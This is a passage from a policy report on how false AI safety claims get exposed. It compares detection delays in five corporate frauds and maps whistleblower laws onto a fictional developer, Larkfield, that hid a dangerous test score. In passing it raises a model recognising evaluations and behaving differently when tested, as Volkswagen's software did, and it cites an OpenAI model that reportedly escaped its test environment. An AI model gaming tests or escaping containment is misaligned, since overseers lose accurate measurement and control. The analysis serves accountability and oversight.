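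The table counts an authority as having acted when it first moved publicly against the company. Opening a file doesn't count, because the SEC opened several on Bernard Madoff without stopping him. The starting dates are approximate, and some come from prosecutors' accounts.

| Case | Deception began | First credible warning | Authority acted | Public exposure | Detection delay | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
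| Madoff | By 1992 | June 1992 | December 2008 | December 2008 | At least 16 years 6 months | 16 years 6 months |
| Enron | 1997 | September 2000 | October 2001 | November 2001 | About 4 years | 1 year 1 month, from a newspaper article |
| Theranos | 2010 | March 2014 | January 2016 | October 2015 | About 5 years | 1 year 10 months |
| Volkswagen | 2008 | May 2014 | September 2015 | September 2015 | About 7 years | 1 year 4 months |
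| Wirecard | 2015 | February 2016 | June 2020 | June 2020 | About 5 years | 4 years 4 months |

Volkswagen's deception lasted seven years, and for more than five of them no one outside the company had evidence of it. Most of the delay in exposing Enron and Theranos also came before the first outside warning. The frauds at Madoff's firm and Wirecard lasted mainly because authorities disregarded warnings.

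### Warnings that authorities set aside

Madoff, a New York stockbroker, reported steady profits from trades he never made, and used other clients' deposits to pay clients who withdrew money. The SEC received six substantive complaints about him between June 1992 and December 2008, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. *The SEC Repeatedly Missed Opportunities To Nail Madoff, According to Report* (2009) dates the last five to May 2000, May 2003, April 2004, October 2005 and December 2006.

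The 1992 complaint was about two accountants who had collected money from investors and placed it with Madoff. The SEC suspected them of running a Ponzi scheme and shut their business down, but didn't check whether Madoff held the money. According to Courthouse News, H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, later told the Senate that the agency would very probably have uncovered Madoff's fraud that year if it had asked him for records.

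Harry Markopolos gave the SEC's Boston office a much more direct warning in May 2000. He had no inside access, but worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to copy Madoff's results. From Madoff's marketing material and public market prices, he concluded that the supposed strategy couldn't produce such smooth profits and that the market for the necessary options was too small. He resubmitted his warning several times with more evidence. The response delay was 8 years and 7 months from his first submission. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House’s Madoff probe* reports that Markopolos told Congress the SEC could have stopped the fraud in 2000 at under $7 billion. By the time of Madoff's arrest, potential losses had reached $50 billion.

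The SEC had the information and the legal power to demand more. Its inspector general found that it conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff, none of them competently. Staff accepted his inconsistent answers, and some of them didn't understand options. Two teams examined him without knowing about each other until he told one of them, according to The Washington Times (2009). The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that a financial or other improper connection with Madoff had influenced the staff. The financial crisis eventually exposed him, when clients asked for more money than he had. He confessed to his sons, and they went to the authorities.

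Wirecard was a German payments company that claimed large profits from business partners in Asia. Prosecutors date its false accounts to 2015. The Financial Times began to question its accounts that April, and in February 2016 a group of short sellers calling itself Zatarra published a report accusing the company of fraud and money laundering. BaFin, the German financial regulator, treated the report as possible market manipulation. That suspicion was reasonable, since the short sellers were anonymous and stood to profit from a fall in the share price, but BaFin also needed to investigate the allegations against Wirecard.

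In January 2019 the Financial Times published stronger evidence, based on documents from Wirecard's Singapore office, where company lawyer Pav Gill had investigated suspected forgery. Wirecard denied the allegations and sued the newspaper. BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's reporters. It also asked a small private panel to review the company's accounts, but the panel had produced no result by the time Wirecard collapsed. The response delay was 1 year and 5 months even when counted from the Financial Times article.

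Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved the company's accounts for years, at times relying on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank that supposedly held the money. In June 2020, EY refused to sign off on the accounts because nobody could find €1.9 billion. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has denied wrongdoing.

The SEC could have learned that Madoff's trades didn't exist by asking the firm that clears American share trades, and EY or BaFin could have learned that Wirecard's money wasn't there by asking a bank. The warnings in both cases passed the first four of the six steps that Larkfield's engineer would face (access, recognition, willingness and a recipient) but failed at verification.

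### Deceptions that outsiders could hardly see

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators tested the cars in laboratories, so their measurements were accurate but supported Volkswagen's false claim that the cars met the limit.

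Researchers exposed Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud without looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European governments that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The council published the results in May 2014.

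Much of the 16-month response delay came from Volkswagen's false answers. The California Air Resources Board and the Environmental Protection Agency took up the findings at once, but Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a recall that it said would solve the problem. California tested the recalled cars and found that the problem remained. The two agencies then made clear that they wouldn't approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did. The five years before that delay are harder to excuse, because engineers at Volkswagen knew about the software and, as far as is publicly known, none of them told a regulator until the investigation was well under way.

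Enron, a Texas energy trader, booked profits it hoped to make in future years and hid debts in partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief. It later corrected its accounts back to 1997. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal reported that much of the profit at Enron and similar companies consisted of estimated gains that hadn't yet brought in any cash. He found this in public filings, but the terms of the partnerships were in documents that outsiders couldn't see. The article appeared only in the paper's Texas edition, and nobody seems to have filed a complaint with the SEC based on it. The response delay for Enron therefore measures how long the SEC took to notice a public warning.

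Before Fortune magazine questioned Enron's share price in early 2001, three Enron executives flew to New York to try to talk the editors out of the story, and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, telephoned the managing editor to complain, according to a New York Times account cited by Dyck and colleagues. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to Lay with her concerns in August 2001. He passed them to Enron's usual law firm, which had advised on some of the deals and saw no need for a full inquiry. Enron's auditor, Andersen, had approved the accounts. The SEC began asking questions in October, a day after Enron announced a large loss, and Enron corrected its accounts three weeks later.

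Theranos, a California start-up, claimed that its machine could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. But it ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines, and its own machine gave unreliable results. Prosecutors dated its deception of investors to 2010, and juries convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud in 2022. Theranos was privately owned, so it published no detailed accounts and short sellers couldn't bet against it.

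Tyler Shultz, a young Theranos employee, saw that the company was avoiding a routine check. American laboratories must regularly test samples of unknown content with the same methods they use for patients. Theranos tested these samples on other manufacturers' machines but tested some patients' blood on its own. In March 2014 Shultz described this under a false name to New York's health department. An official replied that such a practice would break the rules, but no public action followed. He then complained to Holmes, got a contemptuous reply from Balwani, and resigned.

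John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal heard about the problems in early 2015 and published his findings that October, despite legal threats from Theranos against him and his sources. Meanwhile Erika Cheung, another former laboratory employee, had written to the federal agency that oversees laboratories and can inspect and close them. Inspectors arrived within days, and in January 2016 the agency announced that the laboratory's failings put patients in immediate danger. The announcement came four months after Cheung's letter and 22 months after Shultz's email, which had not gone to the agency.

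### What exposed cases can and cannot show

Researchers can study only the deceptions that somebody exposed, and these may differ from the ones that stayed hidden. A company that forges its cash balance will eventually need the cash, while one that hides a bad test result may never face a similar need. Deceptions of the second kind could be common and still rarely appear in the record. The Andersen study is an attempt to account for this selection problem, but it covers companies that are audited every year. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for safety claims.

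The five cases are also remembered because they were large or lasted a long time, which makes them unusual among exposed frauds. The typical fraud that Dyck and colleagues studied lasted about 1.2 years, according to the dates in the lawsuits. But any average leaves out frauds that nobody ever exposed, so it underestimates how long frauds in general go undetected. For AI developers, the five cases are therefore better evidence of how exposure fails than of how long it usually takes.

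Financial fraud can resemble false safety claims. In 43 percent of the frauds in the 2010 study, the company didn't have to correct its accounts. Some of these frauds involved claims about products. Ascend Communications, for example, announced that it would ship a new modem before a competitor did, although its supplier, among others, had strong reason to think it couldn't. A few employees exposed frauds after worrying about safety in the ordinary sense. One was George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, who later said he wouldn't do it again.

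In both fields the company writes the claim and holds the evidence, and a few employees know that the two don't match. But several of the ways in which financial fraud comes to light would work less well for a claim about an AI model's safety:

- Banks, clearing houses and customers keep their own records of a company's money. Only the developer may have a record of a test on an unreleased version of a model.
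- Short sellers and analysts exposed 28 percent of the frauds that managers and directors hadn't revealed themselves. Short sellers need shares they can bet against, and some developers are privately owned. Even at a listed company like Google's parent, a misleading system card might barely move the share price.
- Accounts follow rules that are the same for every company. Each developer writes its own risk thresholds, which leaves more room for dispute.

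### Why Volkswagen is the closest match

Volkswagen made a claim about a product and had test results to support it. The results were real, like Larkfield's score of 31, but the cars behaved differently under the conditions that mattered. Somebody had to test the cars again under other conditions to reveal this, because bank records couldn't have shown it.

West Virginia University's engineers could detect Volkswagen's excess emissions because the cars were on sale, the instruments existed and the law set a numerical limit. L4 is also on sale, but an outside analyst has no comparable instruments or legal limit, and access to the product is less useful than it was with the cars. Volkswagen's cars passed the regulators' tests but polluted more on the road, so anyone with a car and the right instruments could find the problem by driving it. With L4, the version on sale gives the reassuring result,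 so an analyst would need a jailbreak or the unrestricted model to run an equivalent test.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised a test, but an AI model may recognise one without anyone having intended it. Its developer may therefore publish a misleading result in good faith. To prove bad faith, an investigator would need the company's internal messages and test logs as well as a second set of measurements. In the Volkswagen case, the measurements came first and gave regulators grounds to demand an explanation.

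## When the law protects an employee who reports

Investigators need to know that a company's internal messages and test logs exist before they can seek them, and they often learn this from an employee. The employee may lose her job for speaking, since most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids. She therefore needs to know whether her report would be a protected disclosure. A report is protected if its subject, its recipient and the person making it meet the conditions set by a law that forbids retaliation. Retaliation is dismissal or other harm done to someone because of a report.

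Suppose four people know that Larkfield, the fictional developer, has not published L4's score of 72. A safety researcher ran the test. A product engineer saw the score while preparing L4 for customers. A self-employed biologist graded the answers under contract. An employee of an outside evaluator found the score in files that Larkfield shared. All four could make the same report, but the law would protect them differently.

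### The conditions for protection

Whistleblower laws differ on five points:

- Who reports. Nearly all of them cover employees, some cover contractors, and few cover people who work for another firm.
- What the report is about. It may have to concern a breach of the law, or one kind of breach such as fraud on investors. Some laws also cover dangers to the public.
- Who receives it. A law may protect a report to an agency but not one to a manager, or the reverse. None of the American laws below expressly protects a disclosure to the press.
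- What the employee believes. Usually she needs a reasonable belief, not proof.
- What she must prove afterwards, if the company punishes her and she sues.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a belief as reasonable if someone with similar expertise would have held it in the same circumstances. Even if a court later accepted that L4's graders had been too generous, the safety researcher's disclosure could still have been protected, because she had a log showing 72 and a card showing 31.

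The employee usually has to show first that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If Larkfield dismissed the researcher and said it was closing her team, emails from before her report that discussed closing the team would give the company a strong defence, while emails complaining about her report would help her case. Ganz and Koch add that California law presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut this.

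### California's general law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of federal, state or local law. They can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Until 2026, section 1102.5 did little for someone who knew that a system card was misleading, because California had no rule specifically about such cards. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks gave employees a violation to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports such a statement to the authorities. The product engineer therefore has as much protection as the safety researcher, provided she reports the false claim and doesn't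 just say that L4 is dangerous.

Ganz and Koch worry that companies will argue that whistleblower law doesn't cover a safety researcher's warnings because the researcher was "merely doing their job." Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code rules out that argument in California, because it applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's duties.

The section doesn't cover contractors. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. California law would help her, since it presumes that workers are employees unless the company shows otherwise. But the law has many exceptions for professionals, so the biologist couldn't be confident of winning.

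The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, since she can seek damages and reinstatement.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 also created Labor Code section 1107.1, which protects a "covered employee" who reports that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the developer has broken no law. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

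A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and damage caused by the theft of a model's weights. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft. A narrow reading might cover only the team that studies catastrophic risks. The safety researcher qualifies under either reading, but the product engineer probably doesn't.

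Even a covered employee may find it hard to tell whether a danger is large enough to qualify. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall just short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might too. The safety researcher knows that L4 gave useful answers to 72 questions, but she can't calculate how many people a novice might kill with them. She can't avoid the definition entirely by reporting that the card is misleading, because SB 53's first ban also concerns catastrophic risk, but a false claim about the framework is easier to identify.

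Section 1107.1 allows a court, before trial, to order a developer to stop retaliating against a covered employee if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The court must consider whether the case would frighten other staff into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can also order the developer to pay her legal fees. The two-step rule on proof applies.

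Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. It may withhold a report from an officer or director accused in it, but the act doesn't require it to. If the researcher accused Larkfield's chief executive, for example, the company could still show him her report.

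An employee can use this process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. According to the Institute for Law & AI, someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion has used the process correctly and may still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes her.

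The act doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so Larkfield could put its own lawyers in charge of it, although their duty is to the company. It also doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. If only five people could have written about the score of 72, leaving off a name would do little to hide who wrote the report.

### Reports about fraud on investors

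Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Section 806 protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of the SEC's rules. The employee can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days of her complaint.

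The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress extended the protection to employees of such subsidiaries in 2010.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own. Two employees of private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds had reported suspected fraud affecting the funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so a rule limited to public companies' own staff would have protected none of the people who did the work. The case concerned contractors accused of retaliating against their own staff, so it offers less help when the public company retaliates by ending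 the contract.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court made retaliation easier to prove. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, said colleagues on the trading side had pressed him to skew his research. He told his supervisor, and UBS dismissed him, saying it was cutting costs. The Court ruled that Murray didn't have to prove UBS meant to retaliate, only that reporting the pressure contributed to his dismissal. An appeals court overturned his jury verdict again in 2025 because the trial judge had explained "contributing factor" too loosely, but the Supreme Court's rule on intent still stands. That rule would help Larkfield's researcher, because managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for reporting a problem.

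The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets an employee sue for retaliation without going to the Labor Department first, and she can recover double her lost pay if she wins. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the Act's anti-retaliation provision protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law but had not told the SEC before his employer dismissed him, so he had no claim under Dodd-Frank. The SEC's rules now also require the report to be in writing.

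Dodd-Frank protects employees, including those at private companies, if they report a possible breach of securities law to the SEC before the company retaliates. An employee who tells her manager first, as many companies ask, can lose this protection if the company retaliates before she reports to the SEC.

### What changes when a developer lists its shares

If Larkfield is private and the researcher tells her manager that the card misled investors, neither federal law protects her, but section 1102.5 does if she works in California. Once Larkfield is a public company, section 806 protects her for telling her manager the same thing, wherever in the United States she works. Under *Lawson*, it can also protect employees of Larkfield's contractors.

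Even at a listed company, not every safety concern is a report about fraud. The researcher must reasonably believe that the facts amount to one of the offences in section 806, though she needn't use legal language. "Larkfield told investors that L4 was below the threshold, and our own test put it above" is clearly about investors, while "L4 could help someone make a pathogen" doesn't mention them.

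The section applies once a company has a class of shares registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. Filing to sell shares isn't enough, so although Anthropic filed in 2026, its employees gain the protection only when the registration takes effect. The same test applies to OpenAI. For xAI, now the AI unit of SpaceX, coverage depends on whether SpaceX is a public company and includes the unit in its consolidated accounts. Employees can check EDGAR, the SEC's public database, which records when a registration takes effect and contains public companies' annual reports.

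### Giving secret documents to the authorities

A law that protects an employee from dismissal doesn't necessarily allow them to hand over the evidence. Larkfield's log of the unpublished test could contain trade secrets, such as the method it used to train away L4's refusals. Wrongfully disclosing trade secrets can lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity isn't limited to the developer's employees, so the biologist and the evaluator's employee can use it too.

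This provision doesn't excuse breaking into a computer system to get the documents. The safety researcher has permission to read the log, but a product engineer who borrowed her password would be taking a much greater risk. The provision also doesn't mention foreign officials, so a Californian employee who sent the log to the European AI Office couldn't count on its protection.

The immunity also requires a suspected violation of the law, whereas SB 53 lets the researcher report a catastrophic risk even when no law has been broken. If she reported only the danger, the developer couldn't lawfully dismiss her for it but might be able to sue her over the documents. Also reporting a suspected false statement would greatly reduce the risk of a lawsuit, so her protection can depend on how she describes the problem as well as on her evidence.

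### The European rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, protects a wider range of people, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Before then, it protected someone who reported an AI problem only if the problem broke another European law it covered, such as a rule on product safety or data protection.

The directive covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers and people who work under a company's contractors and suppliers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally breaking it. This could matter at Larkfield, where each number on the card is accurate but the card leaves out the most important test.

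Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, employees can report through the company's internal channel or directly to an authority. The directive also allows public disclosure in some circumstances. An authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond to its substance within three months. California's SB 53 doesn't set these deadlines for the state's attorney general.

Someone punished for reporting has an easier case to make than in the United States. Once she shows that she made the report and then suffered harm, the court must presume the two are connected, and the company has to justify its action.

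Each country applies the directive through its own law, so remedies and penalties vary. A Larkfield employee in Dublin could rely on the directive. An employee in San Francisco who reported the same matter to the European AI Office would find it much harder to hold Larkfield liable for retaliation in a European court.

### Dangers that break no law

The strongest argument for protecting reports of lawful dangers is that the law lags behind the technology. Suppose, to adapt an example from the Institute for Law & AI, that a company's tests show a jailbroken model gives a novice excellent help in making conventional explosives, and the company releases it without comment. This danger isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the act's list of weapons includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. If the company has made no false statement and broken no other rule, an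 employee who warned the government would have little protection in California.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who warned a government body that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment, before one did and reached Hugging Face's systems. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. She would have had to identify a legal violation in something that hadn't happened yet.

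Other laws already protect such warnings. Illinois protects any employee who reports a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York has a similar rule, and so does the federal law that covers most civil servants.

Federal courts have given some content to the phrase "substantial and specific danger", despite the objection that nobody can tell what it covers. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a police chief had warned that reduced patrols were endangering drivers on a busy road. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Likelihood is harder to show for L4 than for a road, because L4 has only test scores and no accident figures. The researcher could easily show that a pathogen would be terrible, but not how likely a novice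 was to make one.

The vagueness therefore remains a problem, both for a company that wants to know what it must tolerate and for an employee who wants to know whether she is protected. SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths doesn't solve it, because nobody can reliably estimate how many deaths a new model might cause. A broad standard at least lets the employee argue from what she has seen.

A second objection is that secrets could leak. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and a published warning might teach criminals how to use a dangerous ability. These are good reasons to restrict who may receive the details, but much weaker reasons to deny protection to all reports of dangers that break no law, since an employee can tell an official in confidence about L4's biology results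 without telling the public. The official needs secure storage for the results and enough expertise to understand them.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The text, in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports about three things:

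- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; and
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

An employee would need only a reasonable belief to be protected. She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or someone at the company with authority to act. She would have to complain to the Department of Labor first, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay, and damages. No contract could take these rights away, even one requiring private arbitration.

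The bill has considerable support but hasn't passed. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

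Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, so Grassley will no longer lead the Judiciary Committee, but half of the original sponsors will be in the majority.

Another federal bill could remove some of the protection employees already have. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act contains its own whistleblower provisions but would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). If the act displaced SB 53's ban on false statements, the product engineer could no longer rely on that ban when she reported the card under section 1102.5.

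### Proposed amendments

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, wants Congress to pass the bill with changes, which Gitau and colleagues set out for the group in July 2026. The first would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which appear in no other federal whistleblower law. Larkfield's managers could claim that planning to repeat the test was an appropriate response, and the researcher would then have to argue about the quality of the managers' plan as well as the danger. The problem may be smaller than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the bill protects employees who reasonably believe the response was inadequate. Deleting the words would still remove an argument that could take years to settle.

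They would also add violations of state AI laws. Larkfield's card might break the federal ban on deceptive practices as well as SB 53, so the researcher may not need this change. It would matter more to someone who knew a developer had ignored its own safety framework, which California forbids but federal law generally doesn't.

Several proposals deal with the pressures on staff. One would expressly include shares when calculating double pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in shares. Courts haven't settled whether an employee can recover shares she hadn't yet fully earned. Other proposals would treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, adopt California's 90-day presumption, and let courts intervene before a case is over. The proposals would also protect a colleague who helped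 the researcher make her report and someone who refused an unlawful order.

Under the group's proposal, companies that retaliated could be fined up to 1 percent of their worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $2 billion, that is up to $20 million per violation, compared with $10,000 in California. Individual managers could go to prison. The proposal would also restrict contracts that discourage reporting and protect some public disclosures. These changes would strengthen the law but give senators more to object to, which is a serious drawback for any attempt to pass it by unanimous consent.

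### How the laws treat the four people

The table assumes that each person has a reasonable belief and reports to a recipient the law recognises. The American rows also assume that the person works in California.

| Law | Safety researcher | Product engineer | Self-employed biologist | Evaluator's employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5, for a report that the card is misleading | Yes | Yes | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | Probably, but only against her own employer |
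| SB 53, for a report of catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, for a report of fraud on investors if Larkfield is public | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Against her own employer, if it is Larkfield's contractor |
| Dodd-Frank, after a written report to the SEC about securities fraud | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably, but only against her own employer |
| EU directive, if she works in the EU and reports a breach of the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
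| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only against her own employer |
| Trade-secret immunity, for a confidential report of a suspected violation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The safety researcher has the most options. She could report both the false card and the danger to the attorney general, and write to the SEC if investors had relied on the card. The product engineer should focus on the false statement, because SB 53's protection for reports of danger probably doesn't cover her.

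The biologist has seen L4's answers but has almost no protection in California if Larkfield ends her contract. The federal bill would help her more than it would help either employee, because section 1102.5 already protects both of them.

Section 1102.5 probably stops the evaluator from dismissing an employee for reporting Larkfield to an agency, because it doesn't require her own employer to be the one breaking the law. But Larkfield, which doesn't employ her, could respond by refusing to let her firm test its next model. None of the American laws in the table clearly prevents this, and the federal bill as introduced wouldn't either. Some evaluators test models under unpaid partnerships, which makes it harder still to call them contractors under Sarbanes-Oxley.

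Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would treat a company as that person's employer if its contract lets it influence the person's work. Europe's directive already provides much of this protection. It protects firms connected to the person who reported, and the reprisals it forbids include cancelling a contract for services.

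## What an employee risks and gains by reporting

If Larkfield punishes its safety researcher for reporting the score of 72, a law against retaliation lets her claim compensation, but it may not keep her in her job while her case is pending. Trevor Murray's case against UBS was still in the courts 13 years after the bank dismissed him. The researcher therefore has reason to work out what she could lose and what her report might achieve before she reports anything.

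### Weighing the gains against the losses

An economist would expect her to report if her expected gains exceed her expected losses:

*d × V + q × A > r × (E + S + F) + L*

The gains are on the left:

- V is the value she places on preventing harm, measured as the most she would pay to be certain that Larkfield corrects the card.
- d is how much her report raises the chance of a correction.
- A is the size of a whistleblower award, which is a share of the money a government recovers, paid to the person whose information led to the recovery. Her chance of getting one is q.

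The losses are on the right:

- E is the equity she would lose, S is the salary she would lose while out of work, and F is what she would lose later if other employers avoided her.
- r is the chance that Larkfield retaliates and she suffers those losses.
- L is what she spends on lawyers, whether or not Larkfield retaliates.

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose retaliation would lose her $1.2 million in shares that Larkfield could cancel or stop her from selling, $250,000 in salary and $550,000 in later earnings, for a total of $2 million. She puts the chance of retaliation at 40 percent, so she expects to lose $800,000, plus $50,000 for a lawyer. An award would be $2 million, but she has a 5 percent chance of getting it, so she counts it as $100,000. The prospect of a correction must therefore be worth at least $750,000 to her. If her report raises the chance of a correction by 25 percentage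 points, V has to exceed $3 million ($750,000 ÷ 0.25), which is more than she would lose in the worst case.

The table shows how far V could fall if one number changed and the others stayed the same.

| Change | V must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $3.0 million |
| Her chance of an award rises from 5 to 20 percent | $1.8 million |
| Her report raises the chance of a correction by 50 points instead of 25 | $1.5 million |
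| The chance of retaliation falls from 40 to 20 percent | $1.4 million |
| Larkfield can't touch her shares | $1.1 million |

The order of the rows depends on numbers I assumed, not on data from a real case, but each row corresponds to something a government or company can change. For example, a competent regulator makes a correction more likely, and a ban on cancelling shares protects the employee's equity.

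In the inequality, a 40 percent chance of losing $2 million counts as no worse than a certain loss of $800,000. Someone whose shares are most of her savings would probably fear the gamble more. Even without retaliation, she may lose money, because a report that damages Larkfield reduces the value of her shares. But staying silent can also hurt her if she helped prepare the card and investigators later ask what she knew.

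### Why more witnesses may not help

If somebody else reports the misrepresentation, the researcher still benefits from the corrected card and loses nothing. Her colleagues can reason the same way. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

Suppose that N people know about the score. Each gains b if anyone reports it, and anyone who reports it loses c, which is less than b. Each would report if she knew that nobody else would, but would prefer to leave it to a colleague. Diekmann's solution assumes that everyone reports with the same probability, p, which makes reporting and staying silent equally attractive.

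Someone who reports gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b unless all the others stay silent too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). The two choices are equally good when:

*(1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b*

The chance that all N people stay silent is (1 − p)^N, so:

*chance that nobody reports = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))*

If the harm a witness suffers by reporting is half as large as the benefit each witness gets when someone reports, c/b is 0.5. With two witnesses, each has a 50 percent chance of reporting, and the chance that nobody does is 25 percent. With ten, each has about a 7 percent chance of reporting, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 46 percent. If each of the ten still had a 50 percent chance of reporting, the chance that nobody did would be about one in a thousand.

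Several of the model's assumptions may fail at an AI company. In the model, one report is enough, but an agency may not believe the researcher until a second witness confirms the score, which would make extra witnesses more useful than the formula implies. Witnesses also differ in what they would lose. An engineer who has sold her shares and accepted another job may find it much easier to report than a colleague whose visa depends on Larkfield.

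Employees can also talk to each other, and those who report together may be harder to punish than one who reports alone. But talking is risky too, since a colleague may tell a manager. The model also allows only one decision, whereas real witnesses can wait to see whether somebody else acts. The result may therefore be a long delay instead of permanent silence.

Experiments support only part of the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that cases where nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew, contrary to the theory. The subjects risked small sums in a laboratory, so the result may not carry over to people risking their careers. The safest conclusion is that a company with thirty witnesses isn't thirty times as likely to have a whistleblower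 as a company with one.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees would normally find it easier to speak, because they no longer have a salary to lose. But until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant they could lose their vested equity (shares in the company that they had already earned) if they spoke.

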